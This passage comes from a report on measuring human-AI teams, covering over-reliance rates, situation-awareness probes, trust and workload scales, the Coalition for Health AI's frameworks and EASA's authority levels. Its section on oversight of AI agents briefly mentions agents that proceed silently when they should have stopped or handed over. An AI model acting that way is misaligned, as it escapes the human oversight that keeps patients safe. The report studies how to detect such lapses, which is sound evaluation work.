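People who accept the AI's answer may also not be relying on it, since they might have given that answer anyway. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, people working alone would get 96 of the AI's 120 wrong cases right. With the AI they get 36, a loss of 60. In the other 880 cases they would get 704 right alone and get 814 right with the AI, a gain of 110. The net gain of 50 cases is the team's five-point advantage over the person alone. Real errors overlap, so to measure these effects a tester has to ask people for their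 own answer before showing them the AI's. But committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work.

The over-reliance rate is the less certain of the two because it comes from only 120 cases. Even if all the decisions were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 78%. A tester can narrow the interval by planting extra wrong answers, at the risk of making people suspicious. The tester must then weight the results to match the AI's real error rate when calculating the team's score.

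### A scheme of team measures

These rates show what people did but not why. Wojton and colleagues argue that mission outcomes alone cannot expose a team's weak points. They sort the other things worth measuring into capability (what the team brings to the test), interaction (what changes while it works) and performance (what results), and apply these categories to the team, the person and the machine. The table gives examples from each part of the scheme.

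| | Capability | Interaction | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Compatible knowledge of the mission, clear roles | Shared awareness, team trust, transfer of work between members | Quality of joint decisions, task success, time taken |
| Person | Training, mental model, physical fitness | Situation awareness, trust, attention, fatigue | Errors, reliance, time taken |
| Machine | Sensors, algorithms, stored knowledge of the mission | Its picture of the situation, monitoring of threats, use of processing power | Errors, robustness, time taken |

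The scheme treats people and machines alike. A tester who examines the officer's attention should also examine how the aid divides its processing between nearby and distant vessels. The scheme also allows for a person or machine that performs badly without harming the team's result, which is reassuring if a teammate covered the mistake but not if the scenario was easy. However, the scheme is a checklist that the briefing draws from earlier research, and a team could score well on most of it and still fail.

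In April 2024, the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued guidance on human systems integration, the practice of fitting a system to the people who operate, maintain and depend on it. The 13 concepts that the department lists in its AI guidebook come from this guidance. A tester can group them by what operators need to do: understand the system and the situation, decide whether to use the system's output, and act in time. The first group includes the two concepts that came up with the ferry's display: whether people can follow the system's information under pressure and whether they can predict its behaviour.

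### Whether people understand the system

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to reason about it. An officer's mental model of the aid might include the belief that it detects every vessel within five miles. Wojton and colleagues warn that testers can estimate mental models only imperfectly and that different research communities use different terms for them.

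The most direct method is to ask for predictions. The tester plays recorded approaches, stops each one before the aid responds, and asks the officer what the aid will do. If the aid fails in ten of 20 recordings, an officer who always predicts success scores 50%, which may look like partial understanding but shows no knowledge of the aid's limits. The tester should therefore score the failures separately. Even a perfect score covers only failures the tester already knew about, and an officer can memorise that the aid misses wooden boats without grasping that it might also miss a fibreglass kayak. A short interview about the reasons behind a few predictions would show whether the officer understands why the aid fails.

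Questionnaires are quicker. In the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses created, people rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four cover how well they understand what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities, and how it carries out tasks. But someone with a wrong mental model can still rate these highly. The officer who thinks the aid detects everything will agree strongly that they understand its limitations. Testers should therefore treat the four ratings as a measure of how well people think they understand the system, and compare them with the predictions.

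### Situation awareness

Situation awareness concerns the world outside the machine. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defines three levels of it: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An officer can fail at any of them. One may not see the wooden boat, another may mistake it for a buoy, and a third may recognise it but misjudge when the ferry will reach it.

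*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, found 38 measurement tools. Of these, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most extensive evidence of validity. The tester freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions written in advance, then compares the answers with the simulator's record. For the ferry, the questions might be how many vessels are within three miles, which of them must give way, and which will be closest in five minutes. Each question tests a different level of awareness, so the tester can see where it breaks down.

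SAGAT requires freezing the task, so it works only in simulators and similar settings, not on a real ferry. It tests what people remember after the screens go dark, but a sensible officer may not memorize details that are easy to look up. After repeated freezes, people also learn what the tester will ask. If a question mentions a wooden boat, officers will look for one when the simulator restarts. Freezing shortly before the boat appears avoids this but misses the moment of interest, so testers may need separate crossings for the questions and for the critical event.

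An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the screens on and asks questions while the person keeps working. The tester records how long the answers take, since someone who knows where to look will answer faster. This suits work where people depend on displays, but the questions add to the workload and may draw attention to something the person had missed. Eye trackers avoid questions, but they mostly measure perception, and an officer can look straight at a radar echo without understanding it.

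*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM on sensitivity and how well they predict performance. Critics objected that the analysis had selected statistically significant results. By their calculation, this excluded half of the reported effects and made the average effect 56% too high. The probes may still be useful, but this criticism is a reason to distrust any claim that a good SAGAT score guarantees a safe crossing. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. One would expect this, since people who know exactly what is happening can still act too late or choose badly.

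The easiest method is to ask people to rate their own awareness, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). But people can't report what they have failed to notice. The three officers who never looked up during the radio call might rate their awareness highly because, as far as they knew, nothing was wrong.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and memory probes, though some found a moderate one. Self-ratings seem to track confidence and workload instead. People who succeed also tend to rate their awareness more favourably, even if it was poor. Testers who use a self-rating should collect it before telling people how they did. Comparing it with the probe score can be useful, because an officer who is confident and wrong is more dangerous than one who knows they have lost track.

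### Trust and reliance

Wojton and colleagues adopt a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the agent's output. Porter and Fealing (2022) point out in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that people may rely on a system they don't trust because the task is dull or too strenuous to do alone. The reverse also happens, for example when an officer trusts an aid but ignores it because company rules require a visual check.

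To judge whether trust is well calibrated, evaluators need to compare trust scores with the AI's reliability, measured under the same conditions. An average trust score of 6 out of 7 is appropriate for an aid that is nearly always right and alarming for one that is right 60% of the time.

Averages can hide poor calibration. In the invented trial, people accepted 898 of the AI's 1,000 answers, 814 of them right and 84 wrong. Accepting 90% of the answers from an AI that is right 88% of the time looks almost perfect, yet these people accepted 70% of its errors. Suppose 800 of the cases come from busy shipping lanes, where the AI is right 95% of the time, and 200 from the coast, where it is right 60% of the time. The totals are still 880 right and 120 wrong. If people accept about 90% of the answers in both places, their trust matches the AI's average accuracy but is far too high on the coast.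 They accept about 180 coastal answers, but only 120 of the 200 are right, so about 60 or more of those they accept must be wrong.

People's experience of the same AI also differs. If officers each make only 30 decisions with an aid that is right 88% of the time, some will see it get 24 right and others 29, just by chance. An officer who saw six failures has good reason to give a lower rating than a colleague who saw one. The tester should compare each person's rating with the accuracy that person saw, as well as with the AI's overall accuracy.

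### What the trust scales can and cannot predict

The other five TOAST statements are about performance: whether the system helps the person reach their goals, performs consistently, behaves as it should, provides information they feel comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises them. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested the scale on military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both, the answers separated into understanding and performance and predicted people's scores on related concepts. This is decent evidence that TOAST measures a coherent attitude. But the study compared TOAST answers with other scores, so it doesn't show whether the attitude predicts behaviour.

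Porter and Fealing tried to settle that with an experiment in which 294 people, recruited online, played factory workers sorting full bullet cartridges from empty casings. A program called Helper could sort each box for them, and it was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest. In one phase, people could overrule Helper on every box. In the next, they had to choose in advance whether it would sort a whole group of four boxes, with penalties of 1 to 100 points per error. They filled in TOAST before they started and after each phase.

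At first, trust scores reflected Helper's accuracy, falling among people who had the 60% version and not changing significantly among those who had the 90% version. After the second phase they fell by similar amounts in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. Perhaps people resented losing the chance to step in, or the growing penalties made errors more memorable. So a drop in a trust score doesn't necessarily mean that people have noticed a worse system, and testers should expect scores to change when they change the rules of use.

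At the end, TOAST scores had almost no correlation with reliance (r = −0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). This is weaker evidence against the scale than it seems, because the researchers measured reliance by how steeply each person switched to manual sorting as the penalties rose, which may reflect attitude to risk more than use of the software. People also faced the penalties in random order, and most earned a dollar in total. Real officers with a real ship might behave more consistently. Still, a buyer who wants to know whether people will follow bad advice should count how often they do, because no result here suggests that TOAST scores can replace that count.

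In the experiment, people completed an average of 49 decisions and took about 15 on average to settle into a stable pattern of using Helper or not. 12% never settled. A tester who records reliance only over the first dozen cases will therefore mostly observe people who are still deciding whether to use the system.

Other scales have weaker foundations. The most popular is a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, examined whether it skews answers upwards, and noted that designers treat trust as a goal although it may not perfectly predict what people do. Later statistical analyses suggest that the questionnaire's items measure trust and distrust as two related attitudes rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a single total can hide high scores on both. The HRI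 Scale Database, a George Mason University project, scores scales against a checklist of good practice. Its *Trust in Automation* (2025) gives one scale 46%, partly because the developers never defined trust and had too few participants for the number of questions they started with.

Researchers also alter scales to suit their systems. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing the components of a validated survey can easily undermine its validity. Replacing "the system" with "the navigation aid" is probably harmless. Dropping three items that seem irrelevant to ships, or adding one about fishing boats, creates a new, unvalidated questionnaire whose scores are not comparable with those from other studies.

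Yet generic questions can be hard to interpret, because officers may trust the aid's collision alerts but distrust its route advice. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, instead writes the questions for a particular machine and task. The resulting score, which Lee calls responsivity, is meant to show test engineers quickly how well an AI supports people's work in that setting. In one scenario, participants deal with an unverified email that appears to come from the company's IT department. In a pilot, scores were higher and less scattered when the condition was designed to be more responsive, and the tailored questions were easier to interpret. However, some participants had copied and pasted their answers, and work on whether the scores match behaviour was still under way. For now, it is prudent to give a validated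 scale word for word and report any tailored questions separately.

### Workload and the ability to act

Workload is the share of a person's mental or physical resources that a task demands. The standard instrument for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland describe starting with ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, on tasks ranging from simple mental exercises to aircraft simulation. The final version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. In the full procedure, people also compare the six in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and the tester weights the ratings accordingly. Many testers skip this step and take a plain average.

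A plain average has the same weakness as the team's 85%. In this invented example, a higher number always means a greater burden, so a high rating for performance means the officer thinks they did badly:

| | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Poor performance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 47 |
| Officer 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 80 | 47 |

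Officer 1 has too much to do in too little time and may need a second person on the bridge. Officer 2 has time to spare but is struggling to use the display. Reporting only the score of 47 would leave out both findings.

People also fill in the form after the task, so an hour that was calm except for four frantic, dangerous minutes may get a moderate rating. Testers can add a measure during the run, such as how quickly the officer answers a routine radio call, because people with no attention to spare respond late or not at all. They can also measure heart rate and stress hormones, though a rough sea or first-day nerves could change both.

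Workload matters partly because high workload reduces situation awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. Workload can also be too low. An aid that leaves officers with nothing to do for 50 minutes will score very well on workload but produce the boredom that Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

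Several other measures help show whether people can act in time, and most are easier to record. Usability covers how quickly people learn a system, how efficiently they use it, how well they remember it after a break, how many errors they make, and whether they like it. Testers can also count how often teammates intervene in each other's work. Wojton and colleagues cite research in which moderate intervention improves performance and too much harms it, so a higher or lower count is not always better. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists "fan out", the number of similar robots one person can handle efficiently. It is the inverse of the fraction of task time that each robot demands, so if each robot needs a quarter of the operator's time, the fan out is four.

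### Behaviour, surveys and interviews together

The April 2024 guidance questions how well the available scales have been validated, and it advises testers to combine measures of behaviour with surveys and interviews. Suppose two officers each accept 95% of the aid's recommendations. One gives it 6.5 on TOAST, while the other gives it 3 and explains in an interview that there was no time to check anything. The first needs to learn the aid's limits, and the second needs a lighter workload. From their behaviour alone, the company might send both on the same course.

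Each method also makes up for weaknesses in the others. Behavioural measures matter most for safety, provided the AI is sometimes wrong during the test. Surveys can compare hundreds of people, but they measure only what people believe about themselves, and the METR developers were wrong about their own speed. Interviews provide people's reasons, but people often construct these afterwards, so it helps to replay the crossing and ask about particular moments.

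The order of the measurements affects the results. A trust questionnaire given before the wooden boat appears would hint that the aid is not always trustworthy. It is safer to let people finish the scenario, then collect the ratings, and interview people last. When the three methods disagree, averaging them into one score would hide the most useful information, that people's view of the system differs from how they use it.

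None of this justifies a requirement such as "users shall rate their trust at 5 or more". A developer could meet it by making the display friendlier without improving the AI. A limit on the over-reliance rate would be harder to game, provided the tester chooses the AI errors used in the test.

### Teams that include language-model agents

All these instruments assume a fairly stable machine that gives one answer at a time. Agents based on language models plan, take many steps, ask people questions along the way, and may do the same task differently on the next run. *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel at the HFES annual meeting, started from the view that traditional ways of evaluating human-AI teams no longer capture how they work. The panel was to discuss combining objective performance measures with people's own assessments, and measuring communication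 as well as trust.

An agent that replans the ferry company's timetable after a storm might take 200 steps and present one finished plan, which the manager accepts. The over-reliance rate would then come from a single decision. A tester could instead plant an error at step 40, such as a crew whose permitted hours have run out, and record whether the manager inspects that step, how long the error goes unnoticed, and whether it can still be undone. For awareness probes, the tester could pause the agent and ask the manager what it was doing and which sailings it has already cancelled, instead of where the other vessels are. The agent's log provides an exact record to check the answers against.

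Comparing trust with reliability is harder. If the agent's output varies from run to run, two managers with the same task may receive work of different quality, so the tester has to grade what each of them received. The agent's performance also depends on the manager's instructions. A bad plan may result from vague instructions, the agent's poor work or the manager's poor checking, and a single score for the pair doesn't show which. Giving several managers the same finished plan would isolate the checking, but it would leave out everything that happens before it.

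Wang and colleagues organise measures around four phases: forming the team, developing tasks and roles, developing the team, and improving it. This suits agents better than a one-off test because the division of work shifts as people learn to instruct an agent. A trust score from the first day may reflect a way of working that the team no longer uses three months later.

Researchers have been slow to agree on common measures. Damacharla and colleagues found that human-machine teams had no agreed set of benchmark metrics and that researchers described the same metric in similar but different ways. For example, some used "neglect tolerance" to mean how long a robot can run without attention, and others used it for the robot's performance falling below expectations. Seven years later, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, were still calling for standardised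 benchmarks and testbeds. They judged that only two of 12 earlier surveys of the field had covered metrics fully, and that five had not covered them at all. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Jafari, Rushdi and colleagues, 2026), a workshop on measuring teams of people and agents, is due to take place at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on 14 December 2026.

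## Health care: guides written by a coalition

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American nonprofit in which hospitals, software companies and patient groups write shared guides to using AI in medicine. It dates from 2021, and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, is a former family doctor. Healthcare Dive reports more than 3,000 member organisations. In a presentation, CHAI's director of strategy and policy, Orr-Ewing (2025), put the membership at 5,000, including more than 200 health systems. The higher figure may include individual people.

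CHAI works much faster than HFES and without the formal ballots and balance rules that HFES has to follow. Its group on clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, started in the second quarter of 2025, and CHAI (2025) announced the finished framework on 24 December. The HAISTE group had produced no public draft after 21 months.

### How the work groups reach agreement

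Each of these groups works on one use of AI, such as answering the public's health questions or helping insurers decide whether to approve a treatment. In 2026 the groups ran from January to June. CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* shows that the group on ambient AI, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, met for an hour every two weeks. By July it had agreed on 42 practices, according to CHAI (2026).

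The coalition has tried several ways of finding out what its members agree on. For its first general guide, expert groups listed practices, which the wider membership rated in a survey. As CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) explains, a practice entered the guide if at least half of the respondents rated it "extremely important", or if a second round of discussion raised it to that level. An HFES standard needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, but they have to accept an exact text. CHAI's members only had to say how much an idea mattered, which is easier to agree on.

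The group on AI agents combined a literature review with its members' own methods. According to CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, members filled in a slide template with measures that their organisations used or that they had found in print, and staff then merged and anonymised the answers. This adds unpublished experience, which is useful because companies keep most of their safety testing private. But readers can't tell whether a measure came from a hospital or from a company that sells the product.

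CHAI says its groups reach consensus in meetings, and its announcements mention no vote. Anyone can propose a change later through a form. The published list of contributors to the decision support group includes every organisation with at least one person who "showed interest and/or participated", so a listed organisation may not have endorsed the result.

Eight of that group's 11 leaders worked for companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and three publishers of medical reference works (Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and EBSCO). The other three came from MedStar Health and the Mayo Clinic. The group chose to cover tools in which a language model answers a clinician's question from curated medical content and shows its references, the kind of product the three publishers sell.

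### Ten measures for clinical decision support

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for clinical decision support sorts its ten measures under usefulness, fairness and safety. For transparency, CHAI recommends that developers fill in a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and risks. The framework has no measure for privacy and security, the fifth principle in CHAI's general guide.

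| Measure | What the tester records | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion time | How long a user takes to finish a defined task with the tool, over repeated use | None |
| Evidence concordance | Share of answers that agree with specialty guidelines, and share of citations that check out | At least 90% agreement, all citations verifiable, under 5% invented content |
| Detection accuracy | How many real problems (such as drug interactions) the tool finds, and how many of its warnings are right | No number |
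| Hallucination rate and response time | How often the tool invents facts, and how long it takes to answer | Near zero, and much faster than human review |
| Performance by subgroup | Error rates by age, ethnicity, insurance and so on | None |
| Accuracy across sensitive attributes | Accuracy on standard clinical questions for different kinds of patient | None |
| Gap between sites | Change in performance at a new hospital | Roughly 5–10% at most |
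| Clinicians' ratings | Scores for helpfulness, comprehension, correctness, completeness and potential harm | None |
| Safety-related overrides | Share of outputs that clinicians reject or change for safety reasons | None, but track the trend |
| Stress tests | Responses to incomplete, confusing or hostile questions | None |

Of the ten measures, only completion time, ratings and overrides depend on what users do or think, and none of these has an acceptance threshold. The numerical levels all apply to the software and are only suggestions.

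CHAI treats a falling completion time as a possible sign of good design, good training and a tool that fits into people's work. A doctor might take four minutes to look up a dose by hand, 90 seconds with the tool, and 40 seconds after a month of practice. The last drop could mean that the doctor has learned the interface or has stopped opening the references. CHAI expects clinicians to take full responsibility for evaluating the answers, so testers should record both completion time and how often clinicians open the references.

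The ratings come from an evaluation of ClinicalKey AI, an Elsevier product, in which several board-certified clinicians scored 426 pairs of questions and answers, with a procedure for breaking ties. One of their questions was whether an answer could harm patients if someone blindly followed it. This measures how bad an error would be, but not how likely a busy doctor is to follow it.

Overrides come closest to measuring reliance, but they count only the errors that clinicians catch. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month, 100 of them unsafe. In the first month clinicians catch and tag 80, so the override rate is 0.8%. A year later the tool is no better, but clinicians have grown used to it and catch only 30. The override rate falls to 0.3%, which looks like progress, but the number of unsafe recommendations that get through rises from 20 to 70. Something like this may explain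 why radiologists in the blood-clot study rejected fewer flags by the second year.

### Would the measures have caught the problems in the trials?

If a real tool made as many errors as the invented one in the mammography experiment, CHAI's measure of detection accuracy would reveal the problem, and a hospital would probably not buy the tool. But a tool that is right 95% of the time could pass and still mislead clinicians in the other 5% of cases. None of the ten measures would show how often clinicians followed its wrong suggestions, because none scores their final decisions.

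In the eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers using the software missed about 61 of every 100 cancers it overlooked. A hospital that knew only their normal performance would have expected them to miss 29. To find out whether its own readers are affected the same way, a hospital has to compare them with and without the tool.

The Swedish screening trial compared the two ways of working on cancers found and workload. CHAI's framework for decision support could capture the reduction in workload through completion time, but it has no measure of patients' outcomes.

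CHAI's older general checklist is better on this point. It includes questions about whether a hospital will have a real-world clinical outcome to measure, in adequate time and for the right population, and whether the hospital will compare that outcome across groups of patients. In CHAI's worked example, a tool that predicts asthma attacks in children reduces emergency admissions overall, but Black patients still return to the emergency room more often than others at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the criterion as only partly met and asks how the team chose the threshold. The ten newer measures include error rates by subgroup, but those could look fine even if patients' outcomes differed between subgroups.

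CHAI's framework for AI agents does cite some studies of people working with AI. In one, emergency staff triaged 150 cases with AI and 150 in the traditional way. They gave the right priority in 89.3% of cases with AI and 74.7% without it, but these overall figures don't show how staff did when the AI was wrong. In another, resident doctors revised summaries of hospital stays and changed 31.5% of the text when a language model had written the draft, compared with 44.8% when a physician had. Based on this, CHAI lists editing effort as a measure, but it has the same weakness as the override rate, since people also edit less when they read less carefully.

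A hospital could close much of this gap by also measuring its clinicians' over-reliance rate on simulated cases with planted errors. This would take an hour or two of each clinician's time, which is hard to spare in a hospital that is short of staff.

### Human oversight of AI agents

On 29 July 2026 CHAI (2026) announced a guide and a testing framework for AI agents. In a hospital, an agent might take a patient's call, find a free appointment and book it. The work group found no accepted gold standard for evaluating them. Hospitals were also losing track of their agents. One health system had about three times as many agents built with its approved tools as uses that had passed its formal review.

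The guide tells developers to require a person's authenticated approval before anything an agent produces enters the health record, and to mark clearly what the agent added or changed. In phone calls, an agent must hand over to a person whenever it detects a clinical warning sign, and developers may not trade this off against efficiency. CHAI suggests choosing safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same job, and then what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. The guide also cautions that many tasks don't need an agent.

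CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for agents has more than 50 measures. Its most useful idea about oversight is to report three kinds of human intervention separately: reviews that a policy requires, hand-overs because the agent was rightly cautious or unsure, and rescues after the agent failed at something it should have managed. For example, an agent might handle 1,000 calls and pass 200 to staff: 120 because hospital policy requires it, 60 for safety or uncertainty, and 20 because it got stuck on a simple booking. Its escalation rate is 20%, but only the 20 rescues, or 2% of calls, count as failures. A developer judged only on the overall rate could improve it by making the agent less cautious.

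These categories cover only the interventions that took place. The escalation rate doesn't include cases where the agent proceeded silently when it should have stopped, which CHAI gives as an example of an error that a person would seldom make. To find such cases, testers would have to review a sample of the 800 calls that the agent finished alone.

The approval rule is similarly limited, because a signature shows that someone approved the output but not that they read it. In the blood-clot study, some of the radiologists seldom examined the alerts. One of the framework's measures is how much of an agent's output a second layer of monitoring screens. The source cited for this measure treats oversight as error detection, in which overseers differ in how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily they object. Testers would learn more by measuring those two things than by measuring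 how much output is screened.

CHAI warns that its benchmark values are reference points, not pass marks, and that organisations should set thresholds from their own baseline. Members had proposed limits of 5% and 8% for the share of callers who hang up, but the study cited for them was about the use of online health services between 1999 and 2002 and didn't measure hang-ups. CHAI published the measure and disclosed this in a note. Staff couldn't verify the source for another measure and kept it as a candidate. Disclosing these problems helps careful readers, but hospitals still have to work out which of the 50 measures are worth using. A companion map by CHAI marks 32 gaps in coverage and lists no measures specific to passing context from an agent to someone else, where a lot could go wrong.

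### Accreditation, purchasing and regulation

CHAI can't make anyone use its guides. Its influence comes mainly through the Joint Commission, a private organisation that inspects and accredits American hospitals. In June 2025 the two announced a partnership to bring guidance on AI to more than 80% of US health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). In September 2025 they published their first guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which has seven elements, including governance, quality monitoring, staff training, and voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events. It warns of over-reliance but includes no test for it, and it isn't meant to validate the tools themselves.

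In May 2026 CHAI followed this with eight governance playbooks on topics such as policies, staffing, risk assessment and suppliers. More than 150 clinicians and health AI leaders contributed. Days later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, which hospitals can earn by following the playbooks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It certifies organisations, not products. In July the New Jersey network Hackensack Meridian Health announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

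A certified hospital has therefore shown that it manages AI in an orderly way. Its monitoring could include how well doctors decide with a given tool, but the five areas do not specifically mention this. CHAI's risk tool may encourage hospitals to overlook how well doctors decide with AI. One of the 11 factors in its patient-safety rating is human review, and an AI system scores "low" risk on that factor if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts. The AI in the mammography experiment would have scored low on this factor, since a radiologist made every decision.

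Purchasing may have more effect than certification. The joint guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they checked for bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on data like the hospital's own. Hospitals should also settle in the contract who will monitor the tool. CHAI offers a registry of model cards and sample contract terms from the health systems Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. If a hospital writes one of CHAI's voluntary measures into a contract with a numerical target, the measure becomes binding on that supplier.

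The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require user testing only for software that counts as a medical device. Where misuse could cause serious harm, its guidance recommends that manufacturers have representative users carry out the critical tasks in simulated conditions, with at least 15 people from each group of users. A test of that size can reveal a confusing screen, but it is too small to measure over-reliance, because even if none of 15 doctors accepted a wrong answer, the true rate of acceptance could still be as high as 18%. US law also excludes some decision support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Tools that display their references, like those in CHAI's framework, may qualify for this exclusion, and buyers would then have no FDA user test to consult.

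The joint guidance is not binding either, but Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it shares themes with the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices. Preparing for one therefore partly prepares a company for the other.

### Criticisms and the coalition's replies

The most frequent complaint is that large companies have too much influence. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Republican members of Congress objected in June 2024 to the FDA's involvement with CHAI, which included Google and Microsoft. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in start-ups, argued that incumbents would control who could enter the market. In October 2025 two senior health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, accused CHAI in a newspaper article of acting as a "quasi-regulatory"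 body. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

Anderson replied that people had mistaken an interest in transparency for an attempt to be a gatekeeper, and that CHAI had met officials at the officials' request. He said no health care provider had left and several had joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. Companies still supply most of the leadership. Of the nine organisations that led the 2026 group on agents, only Duke runs hospitals. It is hard to say whether this weakened the guides. The lack of thresholds for users suits sellers, but it could equally reflect a lack of evidence, since the framework for agents repeatedly notes that the literature supports no universal figure.

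A second criticism is that CHAI gave up its most ambitious plan. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of laboratories that would test health AI independently, and Anderson later spoke of about 30. None opened under that plan, and CHAI didn't announce its change of direction until June 2025. Anderson now calls the idea a mistake. He says that doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring AI tools after purchase than testing them beforehand, and that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. There is a good argument for monitoring, but monitoring doesn't replace an independent test before purchase. The American Heart Association is working on a smaller laboratory for cardiovascular AI.

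If a rich hospital struggles to oversee a few models, a small one can hardly run ten measures on each of its tools. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for community health centres, lists their difficulties as limited IT, overstretched compliance staff and little power to negotiate with suppliers. CHAI offers free templates that small organisations can adapt. The joint guidance also tells hospitals to use their existing quality and safety committees, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. This is sensible advice, but small clinics will still depend on suppliers for most of their evidence. They would benefit most from a shared laboratory, or from larger hospitals publishing their own test results.

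Because the guides are voluntary, the hospitals that need them most may also be the least likely to use them. Anderson thinks hospitals can innovate quickly and use guardrails at the same time, and a voluntary approach is consistent with the government's statement that it won't let any private group act as its regulator. It is unclear how far the guides have reached hospital wards. In a spring 2026 survey by the professional network Doximity, before the playbooks came out, only 8% of physicians said that their organisation's decisions about AI were clear and that they understood its policies.

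## Aviation and road vehicles: from guidance to approval tests

Unlike hospitals, which can buy an AI tool without following any of CHAI's guides, airlines can't fly with a new cockpit system until an aviation authority has approved it. Carmakers in Europe also need approval for systems that steer and brake, and independent organisations in Europe and the United States publish grades for these systems. Approving or grading a system requires deciding what is good enough. Aviation has more elaborate rules for human-AI teams, but the car tests have clearer pass marks.

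### How the European regulator classifies AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, and its March 2024 concept paper subdivides the upper three.

| Level | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information that has no link to a decision |
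| 1A, augmentation | The AI helps a person gather and analyse information |
| 1B, assistance | The AI also supports the decision, but the person decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | The AI decides and acts within a preset division of tasks, under the person's full oversight |
| 2B, collaboration | The person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as they go |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts, and a person can step in |
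| 3B, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts without supervision |

The ferry company's aid would be level 1B, because it recommends a course and the officer steers. EASA's "human-AI teaming" starts at level 2, where the system can carry out actions itself, but the person can override it at any time and remains accountable.

The concept paper divides level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B) according to who does which task. EASA uses "allocation scheme" for all the tasks the AI may take on, and "allocation pattern" for the tasks it has at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both levels. In cooperation the pattern is also fixed in advance, for example with one pattern for the climb and another for cruising. In collaboration the pattern can change at any time. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude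 and trim without touching the throttles. Collaboration also requires the pilot and the AI to communicate and share an understanding of the situation, which cooperation does not require.

This difference affects how many handovers a tester has to consider. EASA's principles allow a task to belong to the pilot or the AI, but never both. If six tasks can each go to either, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns and 64 × 63 = 4,032 changes between them. A cooperative system makes only a few of these changes, all known before the test, while a collaborative system could in principle make any of them. A handover that nobody has rehearsed is a likely moment for each side to assume that the other has the task.

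### What an applicant has to show about the crew

The concept paper has nine objectives for human-AI teaming and six for systems that people talk to in ordinary language. Each has an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's early view of how an applicant could meet it. The system should build its own picture of the situation and use it to support the pilot's. It should ask for a cross-check when procedures require one, much as two crew members check each other today. In an emergency it should identify the problem, explain the cause, propose a remedy and warn the crew what they will lose by switching it off.

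Some objectives have the AI supervise the person. Under objective HF-07, it should detect poor decisions in time-critical situations, perhaps from stress in the pilot's voice, and suggest a better option. It should also propose alternatives when a pilot has fixed on one solution, and accept the pilot's refusal. EASA admits that the technology may not yet be able to meet some of EASA's objectives.

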